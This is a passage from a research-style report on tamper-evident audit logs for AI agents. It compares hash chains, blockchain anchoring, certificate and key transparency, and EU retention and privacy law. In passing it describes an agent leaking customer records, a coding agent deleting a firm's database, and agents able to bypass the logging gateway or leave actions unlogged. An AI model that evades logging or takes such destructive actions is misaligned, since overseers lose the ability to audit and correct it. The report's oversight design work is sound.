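An old signature can still be trusted after its signature scheme breaks if the firm had the signed root timestamped by a sound method before the break. The timestamp proves that the signature dates from a time when only the keyholder could have made it. Bayer and colleagues extend this to timestamps themselves, and correct a mistake in the 1991 paper by requiring the new timestamp to cover the document as well as the old certificate, in case the old hash function is what failed. For an agent's log, this means hashing every entry again with a new function while the old one is still sound. Forty days of the office log comes to 14 GB, which would take perhaps a few minutes to rehash.

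### Two designs for agents

Sharif's draft format for agent logs uses a hash chain with optional signatures. With signing, each record takes about 2 milliseconds in total, or two minutes of computing a day for the office agent. An outside timestamp adds another 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the draft recommends timestamping records in batches.

The draft is weak for short tasks because each session has its own chain, and the first record in a session doesn't link to anything earlier. If every task is a session, the office firm ends each day with 2,000 chains of about 30 entries. Somebody could delete the whole chain for the leak and leave the other 1,999 intact. Storing the final hash of each session elsewhere would reveal the deletion, but the draft recommends this and doesn't require it.

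The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids that gap by chaining individual events, building a Merkle tree over every hundred events, and combining each tree's root with the previous one. It then posts only the resulting hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together.

The design was tested on simulated logs of 10,000 events, with each kind of change made at ten different positions. The table shows how often the system detected each kind.

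| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing a second version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the very last event because no later hash depended on it. The bottom row matters most, since it shows that the system never detected a second version without outside evidence. The high figures for the chain alone somewhat overstate its protection. The test detected an edit when the next event's stored hash no longer matched, so the simulated forger must have left the later hashes unchanged, whereas a real forger with a little time would recompute them.

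Writing an event to the tamper-evident log took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Every hundredth event took longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the system also had to prepare the blockchain entry. At the fees assumed in the study, logging 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The office agent would post a root roughly every two and a half minutes, which would cost $1.38 a day on the cheaper network or about $4,100 a day on Ethereum. An intruder could still rewrite the record of anything the agent had done since the last root was posted.

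Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. That is mostly right, but a verifier still has to learn from some source which blockchain account belongs to the firm, and a firm with two accounts could post a different history from each. The researchers did not test the system against timestamps or witnesses. They acknowledge that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a time-stamping authority may be simpler and cheaper when both sides already accept one.

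The system also omits reasoning traces because they vary between models and raise privacy concerns, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log them. It can therefore prove which tool call the model proposed but does little to explain why. If the firm loses the stored text of an event, the system cannot restore it, and the blockchain proves only that a record once existed.

### Events that never reach the log

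The main gap in all these designs is that they don't ensure every action is logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly name completeness as a non-goal. If an action bypasses their recorder, it leaves no entry, broken link or wrong hash, so the verifier will correctly report that the log is intact.

Log entries can disappear without tampering. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system that checks an agent's actions and records each decision in a shared file. The record was complete when the tests ran one after another, but 9.66% of the records were lost when two programs wrote to the file at once, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Some lines were also cut off, and the software that read the file skipped malformed lines without a warning.

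Jing fixed the losses by letting only one program write at a time and forcing each record onto the disk before continuing. No records then went missing in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The office agent writes so seldom that it would probably lose far fewer records than the test did. But a firm that runs fifty copies of an agent with one log file should test for lost records, because a hash chain computed over the surviving lines would not reveal that any were missing.

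The usual way to get a complete log is to record at the tool gateway, a single program that every tool call has to pass through. This applies complete mediation, an old security principle that a system should check every access to every object. Tallam extends it to every step of an agent's loop. However, an agent that can run typed commands may be able to bypass the gateway. The best protection is to give the passwords and access tokens only to the gateway. A mail server, for example, will then refuse a request that bypasses the gateway, so a missing log entry matters less because the attempt failed.

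Sequence numbers help reveal entries that are lost on the way to the log. If the gateway numbers each action before recording it, a lost record leaves a gap, such as 1,041 followed by 1,043. This would have exposed the losses in Jing's test. Numbering can't reveal an action that the gateway skips altogether, because that action never gets a number. To detect skipped actions, someone outside the firm has to see the numbers too. If the mail service accepted only messages that carried the next number in order, its records would show how many entries the firm's log should contain.

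Receipts from counterparties are probably the strongest evidence that a log is complete. If the mail service counted 1,501 messages on day 12 and the log has 1,500, one is missing from the log, and the two organisations can find it by comparing message identifiers without sharing the messages' text. Someone has to investigate mismatches, because retries and time zones will cause some harmless ones. Receipts also help check that the log is truthful, because they provide an independent record of where each message went.

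The counterparty could go further and act as the client in Crosby and Wallach's model, where the client submits an event and then asks for an inclusion proof. A mail service that refused to deliver a message until it had seen such a proof would make logging a condition of sending. Browsers already impose a similar requirement on website certificates. It would be much harder to arrange for agents, because they deal with thousands of different services and few of those have any reason to require a proof.

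Nobody outside the firm can give a receipt for what happens inside it, such as the note that the agent saved to memory on day 1. Trusted hardware may help here. A protected part of the processor can sign a statement of which program it is running, and an outsider can compare that with a published version of the gateway. The firm would then find it hard to switch off the recording unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work, and warn that a stolen hardware key or a route outside the protected area would still defeat it. Crosby and Wallach were already wary of such hardware because it has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access, which the firm would have as the owner of the machine.

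## What certificate transparency shows about publicly checkable logs

Tamper-evident logs for AI agents are new, but companies have run similar public logs for website certificates since 2013, on a very large scale. Their experience suggests that cryptography is the easier part of making such logs work. The logs have worked when one party could require logging and another party read the entries.

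### Why the logs exist

When a browser connects to a website, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's address. A *certificate authority* (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browsers trust hundreds of CAs, and any of them can issue a certificate for any address, so one careless CA endangers sites that have never dealt with it.

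In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA), and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Anyone who holds such a certificate and can intercept a person's traffic can pose as the site it names. The survey *SoK* (2023) recounts that most browsers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates after the break-in. Site owners still could not find out what certificates other CAs were issuing in their names.

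A team led by Google responded with *certificate transparency* (CT), according to *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025). Under CT, certificate authorities (CAs) use public, append-only logs to disclose the certificates they issue. This gives the owner of an address a chance to notice a false certificate for it, though it does not stop a CA from issuing one.

### From request to browser

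A certificate usually reaches the browser in these steps:

1. A site owner asks a CA for a certificate.
2. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents but which browsers will not accept, and sends it to several logs.
3. Each log returns a *signed certificate timestamp* (SCT), which is a promise to add the entry to its Merkle tree within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
4. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate and gives it to the owner.
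5. The browser checks the signatures on the SCTs and rejects the certificate if there are too few.
6. Monitors download the logs and look for certificates that the owner did not order.

The promise in step 3 is a compromise. The security engineer Eric Rescorla explains in Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) that CAs issue certificates within seconds. If a log signed a new tree once a day and the CA had to wait for it, a new site would stay offline for twelve hours on average.

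The original certificate transparency specification, RFC 6962, dates from June 2013. Laurie and colleagues drafted version 2.0, which became RFC 9162 in 2021, but Treitz (2026) knows of no implementation that has adopted it (*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*).

### How browsers made logging compulsory

CAs had little reason to take part. Logging is extra work and doesn't make their own customers safer, because an attacker can try to get a false certificate from another CA. Google responded by making Chrome reject certificates without SCTs. According to Educated Guesswork, this threat was credible only if few sites would break, since people would have abandoned a browser that could not open their usual pages. Google therefore had to make logging easy first, so it accepted compromises such as the SCT.

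Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, requires CT for all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018, nearly five years after the specification appeared. Firefox did not enforce CT on desktop until version 135, in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Firefox for Android followed with version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

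Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from two logs if a certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. At least two different operators must run those logs. For years, a certificate authority (CA) that skipped logging broke no Chrome rule, but its certificate did not work in Chrome. Since 15 June 2026, *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs that Chrome trusts to log each precertificate before issuing the certificate, and Chrome can stop trusting a CA that does not comply.

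The system now covers tens of millions of new certificates a day from hundreds of CAs, by Treitz's account, while Chrome trusts logs from only seven operators. Control over the system is even more concentrated because Firefox takes its list of trusted logs from Google. Chrome also stops requiring SCTs if its list of logs hasn't been updated for 70 days, so that an old browser doesn't reject certificates from logs missing from its list.

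### What the browser leaves unchecked

When a browser accepts a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), it verifies a log operator's promise to log the certificate without checking that the certificate is in the log. If a dishonest certificate authority colludes with two dishonest log operators, the operators can sign SCTs for a certificate and never add it to their logs. The browser will accept the certificate, but monitors won't find it in the logs.

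A browser could ask a log for an inclusion proof, but the request would reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. No major browser requests these proofs. CT's designers also expected browsers to exchange the logs' signed roots with one another, a process the designers called gossip. Browsers have no natural way to find and connect to one another, and engineers eventually gave up on the idea.

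Chrome instead checks a small sample of connections. By default, the browser looks up the signed certificate timestamp (SCT) in a way that hides it among many others, so Google doesn't learn which one the browser saw. If the SCT should be in Google's records but isn't, the browser uploads the certificate and the site's name. This catches an unlogged certificate only after somebody has accepted it, and only if the attacker uses it often enough to turn up in the sample. It also depends on Google, which runs the checking service.

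Treitz tested these arrangements with software that searches a model of the system for attacks. The software checked whether CT can always identify everyone whose misconduct caused a false certificate to succeed, without blaming anyone innocent. Plain CT can do this only if the log is honest. Chrome's kind of auditing can remove the need for that assumption, but gossip cannot, probably because it compares roots. Gossip can reveal a log that shows different people different histories, but it can't reveal a certificate that the log never added, because that certificate is missing from every history. Witnesses who countersign an agent's log have the same limit.

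Educated Guesswork concludes that browsers in practice treat SCTs as countersignatures, which are statements by outsiders that they have seen a certificate. It also concludes that a far simpler system could have provided these. Keeler, a Mozilla engineer, does not fundamentally disagree and says that Firefox benefits from not having to deal with Merkle trees. Both still think CT is useful. Merkle trees do let monitors check that a log has not changed or removed earlier entries, so the criticism applies mainly to what ordinary browsers gain from them.

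### Certificates that outsiders caught

The best-known success concerns Symantec, once one of the largest CAs. In 2015, after a false certificate for a Google address turned up in the logs, it emerged that Symantec had issued test certificates for 76 domains that belonged to other people, and 2,458 more for unregistered domains. Google then demanded that Symantec log all its certificates, well before other CAs had to. After more problems, browsers eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

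Browsers stopped trusting Certinomis, a French certificate authority (CA), in 2019. According to the security firm iVision, Andrew Ayer had found one of the CA's faulty certificates using the log-monitoring service he runs. Certinomis had many other problems, so the logs provided only part of the case against it.

In both cases, someone outside the CA read the log entries and could tell that something was wrong. Mistakes are also far easier to catch this way than fraud, because a CA that makes a mistake has no reason to keep the certificate out of the logs.

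### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. On 3 September 2025, Zhang told a public mailing list that the Croatian certificate authority Fina had issued certificates for that address, three of which were still valid (*Incident Report*, 2025).

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a certificate authority, issued twelve such certificates between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina had put them in public logs, but nobody reported the problem for more than eighteen months after the first was issued.

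Cloudflare should have been the first to notice, since it operates CT logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about false certificates. It gives three reasons why it didn't. The monitor failed to send alerts for certificates that named an IP address. Cloudflare had too many certificates of its own for staff to review the alerts by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains. Staff then misjudged two private reports in early September before the message on the mailing list reached the right team.

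The certificates were logged partly by luck. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software don't trust Fina by default, though Microsoft's did. Most programs that look up addresses through 1.1.1.1 don't require SCTs, so they would not have stopped Fina from leaving the certificates out of the logs.

Evidence of the office firm's leak was also in its log for 28 days before anyone looked. Publishing the log would have shortened the delay only if an outsider had a reason to read it and knew enough to see the problem.

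### Monitors with gaps

Few site owners read the logs themselves. Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, note that a monitor has to run continuously and hold copies of the logs, so owners pay a third party to run one and have to trust it. The paper proposes an extension that would let owners verify that the notifications they receive are correct.

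*SoK* observes that monitors can't guarantee a complete list of a site's certificates. A false certificate can therefore be in the logs but missing from the results its victim sees. The victim can't easily tell whether no false certificate was logged or the monitor missed one.

Changes to the logs create new gaps in what monitors see. When a newer kind of log arrived in 2025, McPherrin warned monitors that they would see only part of the system unless they updated their software. One search service, which *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* mentions among complaints about coordination, is an example of how such a change can go wrong.

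The service, MerkleMap, announces in *Static Certificate Transparency* that it will not support the newer logs, so its users will miss any certificate that appears only there. The mailing-list complaints concern a separate problem, which is that operators shut down logs before browsers had retired them. This could leave monitors unable to fetch certificates that browsers still trust.

### When a log fails

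Logs have also failed because of accidents and an attack. In August 2023 a single bit flipped in one entry of a DigiCert log. The log had already committed to the original entry, so nobody could repair the tree and the log had to close. That November an outage made Cloudflare's log miss the 24-hour deadline for thousands of certificates. In May 2020 DigiCert gave up another log after attackers exploited a flaw in its server-management software and may have reached the log's signing key.

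Websites can keep working through such failures because each certificate carries SCTs from several logs. Chrome still counts an SCT that a log signed before it was retired, as long as another comes from a log in good standing. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome requires logs to have 99% availability and fully consistent contents, and engineers on rotation aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

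A bit could flip in an agent's log too, and the mismatch would look exactly like tampering. If the damaged entry were the one about the leak, the firm would have trouble convincing a court that a disk was to blame. A second copy held by another party would settle the question by showing what the entry originally contained.

### Cheaper logs

The old logs became expensive as the web grew. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, says Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, was paying close to seven figures a year to run its logs. It split the logs into six-month pieces of 7 to 10 terabytes, each with its own database, and clients that tried to read everything often overloaded the logs. MerkleMap disputes the cost and calculates that the databases should have cost no more than $200,000 a year.

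The newer static log design stores the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each with 256 hashes or certificates. The server doesn't have to calculate an answer to each request, and other machines can keep copies of popular files. McPherrin cites an estimate that running one such log on a single server costs about $10,000 a year. Static logs also add a certificate to the tree before returning the SCT, so a log can no longer issue an SCT and then fail to add the certificate.

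Let's Encrypt scheduled its old logs to shut down on 28 February 2026. *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed in November 2025 that Chrome stop requiring one SCT from an old-style log, and Chrome's policy no longer includes that requirement.

The static design matters more for a service that holds the roots of many firms' logs than for a single firm, for which cost was never the obstacle. If a million firms each published one root an hour, they would add 24 million entries a day, about the load that certificate transparency handles now.

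### Merkle Tree Certificates

A larger redesign is under way because quantum computers may one day break today's signatures. A signature in ML-DSA-44, one of the new standard replacements, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current scheme. A certificate with two SCTs contains at least three signatures. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that a straightforward switch to the new signatures would break roughly 5% of connections.

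With Merkle Tree Certificates, a certificate authority puts many certificates into one tree and signs only the root, as the engineering site Transparency.dev explains. A website then sends the browser a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. In a tree of a billion entries, the proof is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Logging becomes part of issuing, so a certificate can't work without an entry in a tree.

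The CA now keeps the log of its own certificates, which would be a step backwards without an outside check. Chrome requires certificates that carry their own signatures to have one from the CA and another from a mirror, an independent party that keeps a copy of the log (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). Entries must stay available for at least 14 days after a certificate expires, after which operators can drop them without breaking the log's tree.

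As of late 2026, ordinary websites don't depend on the new post-quantum certificates. Chrome's plan includes a trial with Cloudflare, a first public phase in early 2027 and a dedicated list of trusted issuers in the third quarter of 2027 (Cyber Security News, 2026). Cloudflare plans to start issuing the certificates in production in the first quarter (Zorz, 2026). Let's Encrypt has also chosen the design, and Newsroom America reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is investing more than €1 million in that work.

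### What public logs reveal

A certificate lists the host names it covers, so a public log of certificates also makes those names public. An address such as *payroll-test.example.com* may have been known only to a few employees until its certificate appeared in a log. By 2018, scanners were picking new targets from the logs within minutes of a certificate being issued.

Engineers working on version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency tried to let certificate authorities hide part of a name, so that a log entry would show only that some host under *example.com* had a certificate. They dropped the idea. The log is meant to help domain owners spot false certificates, and an owner reading such an entry would have had trouble telling a false certificate from a real one.

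Some customers kept their certificates out of the logs and accepted browser warnings. DigiCert ended that option on 1 June 2026 and now tells customers who want secrecy to use private certificates, which public browsers don't trust by default. After more than a decade of CT, the solution to its privacy problem is therefore to keep confidential names out of the logs.

Public logging is tolerable for host names because an owner can choose a name that reveals little, but the people whose letters an office agent reads can't control what a public log would reveal about them.

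### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A certificate is a public document that a site shows to every visitor, but an agent's log entry may contain private information, such as a customer's debt. Outsiders caught mistakes by Symantec, Certinomis and Fina by reading the entries in certificate logs. They could not check an agent's log this way if the firm published only the log's root.

Agent log entries would also be harder to check than certificates. A site owner knows which certificates they ordered, so they can recognise a false one. Even then, *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) notes that a monitor can only suspect that a CA misbehaved, whereas an auditor can prove that a log did. If an entry shows that an agent refunded €40, the customer and the payment company might recognise a mistake, but nobody else outside the firm could, because they would have nothing to compare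 the entry with.

Agent logging also differs in scale. Browser makers can examine the conduct of a few hundred CAs one by one, and CAs undergo yearly audits. But agents may have millions of deployers, many of them small firms with no security staff. A thousand firms like the one in the example would write 60 million entries a day, about as many as all the world's CAs write.

The main difference between certificates and agent actions is that browser makers can require proof of logging before their browsers accept a certificate, which is useless until then, whereas an agent's email takes effect as soon as it arrives.

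Other companies, such as model hosts, could conceivably require logging as browsers did. Nearly every agent needs a model host, and there are few large ones. A host could refuse to serve deployers that don't publish their logs' roots, but it sees only what passes through the model, so it could not tell whether a log included every tool call. The requirement would also burden the host's own customers, who could move to a rival. CAs could not avoid the browsers' requirement that way, because their certificates had to work in Chrome.

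A payment company is better placed, since it could demand an inclusion proof before it moves any money. That would cover 150 of the office agent's 60,000 daily steps and do nothing about the leak on day 12, but payments are a sensible place to start. Google also started with a narrow rule. In 2015 it required logging for one expensive type of certificate, and it later extended the rule to Symantec after Symantec's mistakes. A regulator could similarly require outside timestamps from a firm whose agent has already caused harm.

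### Key transparency: public roots, hidden entries

Messaging apps have a problem closer to that of AI agents. Before Alice's phone can encrypt a message to Bob, it asks the app's provider for Bob's public key. A dishonest provider could supply its own key instead and read the message. A public log of everyone's keys would expose the fraud, but it would also reveal who uses the app and when they change phones.

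CONIKS, which Marcela Melara and colleagues designed in 2015, avoids this in two ways. The provider places each user's entry in a Merkle tree at a position calculated from the username with a secret key. It can prove to Alice that a position is the right one for Bob, but she can't calculate positions herself, so she can't search the tree for names. Bob's entry holds a *commitment*, a hash of his key mixed with a random number. People who see the commitment can't work out the key, and the provider can't later claim that the commitment was to a different key.

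The provider regularly publishes a signed root. When Alice asks for Bob's key, she also receives the random number and a proof that the entry is in the tree. Bob's phone periodically checks his entry and warns him if it finds a key his devices did not create. Since each name has only one possible position, the provider can also prove that a name has no entry.

WhatsApp and Apple both introduced key transparency in 2023. In WhatsApp's system, Cloudflare is the outside auditor and checks that each new tree follows correctly from the last. Apple's phones compare roots with one another. Educated Guesswork remarks that this is more natural for iMessage than for browsers because the phones already exchange messages.

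The office firm could borrow much of this. It could file commitments to its agent's entries under each customer's number and publish only the root. A customer could then ask for the entries about her and check that the firm had given her the same answer it would give a regulator. After day 12, four weeks before the firm noticed, each of the 400 customers would have had an entry showing that the agent had sent their record to an outside address.

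Most customers would never have looked at their entries. Bob's phone checks his key automatically because it stores the correct key for comparison, but a customer's phone holds no equivalent reference for what the agent should have done with her record. Even if she read the entry, she might not recognise the address as a stranger's. Indexing the agent's work by person would also make it easier to profile any customer. And the firm could still leave an event out of the log and then give the customer a valid proof that nothing had happened.

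Counterparties such as the mail service and the payment company are more promising readers than customers, and their receipts can already expose missing entries. The firm would show each counterparty only the entries for that counterparty's own transactions. This is the closest equivalent to a site owner checking the logs for certificates they never ordered, and it requires the firm to publish only a root. No counterparty sees the agent's internal steps, so the firm would still have to pay somebody to read those entries, and that reader would need fewer and better alerts than Cloudflare had.

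## What the law requires to be kept and to be deleted

Anyone who checks the office agent's log, whether a payment company or a reader the firm pays, can check only what the firm still holds. Some laws require firms to keep certain records, and others limit what they may keep. Few of the record-keeping requirements apply to an agent that answers mail, but the limits apply to almost everything in its log.

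### The AI Act's six months

The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 covers providers (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and Article 26(6) covers deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Each organisation has to keep only the logs under its control, so a deployer whose provider hosts the whole system may have little to keep.

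Both articles make an exception where other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Neither specifies what a log entry must contain, and for most systems Article 12 doesn't either, so a firm could perhaps meet the six-month minimum by keeping only metadata.

Neither duty applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation published in July that amends the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted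 on fixed dates.

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these rules until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers update agents so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long, though developers may still dispute whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

### Reporting a serious incident

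The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

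The definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The leak of 400 customer records could therefore qualify if the office agent were a high-risk system.

Article 73 contains no express duty to preserve logs. It does require the provider to investigate a serious incident, and it forbids changing the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Whether a log counts as part of the system is debatable. But a provider will struggle to investigate if the relevant logs are overwritten while the report is being prepared, so becoming aware of a serious incident should trigger the provider to save them.

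The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But it probably has little effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Agents outside these rules

Whether a stand-alone system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, lists the high-risk uses. An agent may be high-risk if it filters job applications, allocates work according to employees' behaviour, scores people's credit, prices life or health insurance, decides on public benefits or ranks emergency calls.

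The list does not include agents that answer mail and issue refunds, or coding agents like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. OpenAI's test of its models' hacking ability would probably have been exempt too, because the Act does not cover testing before a system goes on the market. So the logging duties would probably not have applied to either incident, even if both had happened in Europe in 2028.

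The Omnibus also narrows which AI systems in products are high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it serves as a safety component, but that term no longer covers systems meant only for user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

An agent can become high-risk without any change to its code. For example, job applications may arrive in the same inbox as refund requests, and someone at the firm may ask the agent to pick the five best applicants. If the provider never intended the agent for recruitment, the firm may then count as the provider under Article 25 of the Act and take on a provider's duties. The firm should either block such requests or plan to keep six months of logs.

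### Record-keeping rules elsewhere

In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires securities brokers to keep for three years the messages they send and receive about their business. The rule covers messages because of their subject, so it includes those a broker's AI agent writes to a client about a trade. Since 2023 brokers have been able to store electronic records either on write-once storage or with an audit trail that lets someone recreate the original after a change or deletion. The rule requires brokers to keep the content of messages with some protection against tampering, whereas Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act mention neither content nor tampering.

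China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Network operators include owners and managers of networks and companies that provide services over them, so the rule applies to many ordinary businesses, whether or not their AI is risky. Such a log might show that an agent connected to an outside address, but probably not which letter led it to do so.

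Singapore published a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, to make people accountable for them and to monitor them after deployment. The framework is voluntary and creates no legal retention period.

### A legal basis for the log

Under the GDPR, the firm needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 to keep personal data in its agent's log. Consent is a poor basis because a stranger who writes to the firm has not consented to the logging, employees often can't freely refuse their employer, and anyone who does consent can later withdraw it. A contract with a customer covers only what the firm must do to serve her, which is unlikely to include keeping a copy of the agent's reasoning about her.

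Once the AI Act's duty applies, a legal obligation is a good basis for keeping logs for the deployer of a high-risk system. The office firm has no such obligation, and voluntarily adopting an industry standard doesn't create one.

The remaining legal basis is *legitimate interests*, which has three conditions. The firm must have a lawful interest, such as detecting misuse or explaining mistakes. Keeping the data must be necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. People can object to the processing for reasons specific to their situation, and the firm must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims.

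To keep health data, the firm needs a further justification under Article 9, because legitimate interests are not enough. It can keep health data that it needs for a legal claim. This exception covers a customer's lawsuit, but it does not clearly cover a month of letters that nobody disputes. The same problem affects any rolling buffer that holds content. The firm can reduce the problem by keeping the buffer short and giving only investigators access, but it still needs a justification under Article 9.

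Article 25 of the GDPR applies the rules on data minimisation and storage limitation to the design of the system. By default, the firm must process only the data necessary for each purpose, which limits how much data it processes, how long it stores the data and who can see it. OpenTelemetry's default of leaving content out fits this rule better than a product that records everything unless the customer changes a setting. But the duty falls on the firm as controller, even when the developer chose the default.

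### One refund, person by person

In another invented example, a customer called Lind asks the office agent for €60 back because she missed an evening course while she was in hospital. She gives her brother's phone number in case she can't answer. The agent searches for her surname, and the database returns three customers with their addresses. The model's reasoning trace includes a remark that she may be exaggerating. An employee approves the refund and the agent pays it.

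In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that processing personal data is "necessary" for a legitimate interest only if the controller could not reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less. The log's purpose is to explain the agent's mistakes and settle disputes about them. Whether less restrictive means would serve that purpose as well differs for each person in the record.

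| Person | Data in the record | If nobody questions the refund | If somebody disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | Her letter, the hospital stay, the payment, the model's remark | Keep the amount, date and a reason code, and delete the rest with the buffer | Keep the letter and the trace until the dispute ends |
| Her brother | Phone number | Delete | Delete, unless the agent contacted him |
| Two other customers named Lind | Names and addresses | Keep only the number of matches | Keep if the agent may have paid the wrong person |
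| The employee | Name and approval | Keep a code in the metadata | Look up the name if the approval is in question |

Whether data is necessary therefore depends on what happens later. While no one complains, the firm has no use for the two other customers' addresses, but if the money went to one of them, those addresses explain the mistake. The firm can't know on the day of the refund which case applies, and this is a good legal argument for a short buffer with triggers.

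The test is harder to apply than it looks in the table. Software can easily cut the two other customers' addresses from the database results, but Lind's letter is free text, where removing personal details can also remove evidence. Deleting the whole letter on time is usually more reliable than redacting it.

### Requests to delete

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, for example when the controller no longer needs it or never had a legal basis for processing it. If Lind asks for erasure on day 30 and the refund went through without trouble, the firm has little reason to refuse. It still has to keep the payment records that tax law requires, but those are unlikely to include the agent's remark that she was exaggerating.

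Two exceptions to the right to erasure matter most for agent logs. A controller can refuse to erase data that EU or national law obliges it to keep, so a recruiter with a high-risk agent could keep the required log entries for six months despite a rejected applicant's request. It can also refuse if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. Both exceptions apply only as far as the data is necessary. The recruiter could not use the six-month rule to keep content that the rule doesn't cover, and keeping every letter forever in case of a lawsuit would defeat the right to erasure.

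If the firm no longer needs the data but Lind, the customer, needs it for a legal claim, she can demand under Article 18 that the firm keep it and do almost nothing else with it. This helps her only if the buffer has not already overwritten her letter.

### The hospital that kept five entries

In *I v Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered a hospital log that recorded too little. A nurse with HIV was treated at the hospital where she worked, and she suspected that colleagues had read her file. The hospital couldn't tell her who had opened it, because its system showed only the five most recent consultations, identified them by department rather than by person, and deleted even those when the file returned to the archive.

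The Finnish courts rejected her claim for damages because she could not prove that anyone had read the file unlawfully. The European court found that Finland had breached her right to respect for private life. She lacked proof because the hospital had kept poor records, and the national courts had made her bear the consequences. She would have been in a better position if the hospital had allowed only the staff treating her to open the file or had logged everyone who opened it.

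The hospital's log was in effect a rolling buffer of five entries, with no trigger and no names. The judgment is the clearest authority for the view that keeping too few records can also violate privacy, but it was limited to health data in a public hospital. The missing evidence was metadata about who had opened a file and when, so the judgment does not support keeping copies of what people wrote.

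The GDPR came later and doesn't mention access logs. Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk, such as encryption and the ability to keep systems confidential and intact. A firm therefore has to work out for itself which records its security needs. The EU's 2016 directive on police data, by contrast, requires police forces to log when someone consults or discloses personal data and, as far as possible, who did so.

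Breach notification sets a practical minimum for the logged metadata. After learning of the leak on day 40, the firm normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under Article 33, including the approximate number of people and records involved where it can. It must also document the breach. The firm can provide these numbers within hours if the metadata includes recipients and the number of records sent, but if the log contains only "send email, no error", the firm may have to notify without knowing whom the leak affected.

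### Asking to see the log

An access log can also help the people whose data it concerns. The Court of Justice's judgment in *Pankki S* (2023) involved a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank. He had learned that other staff looked at his customer data in late 2013, and in 2018 he asked who they were, when they had looked and why.

The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations, but not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the bank had to take account of those employees' rights. The court added that a person may need a copy of the log data itself if the information would otherwise be hard to understand.

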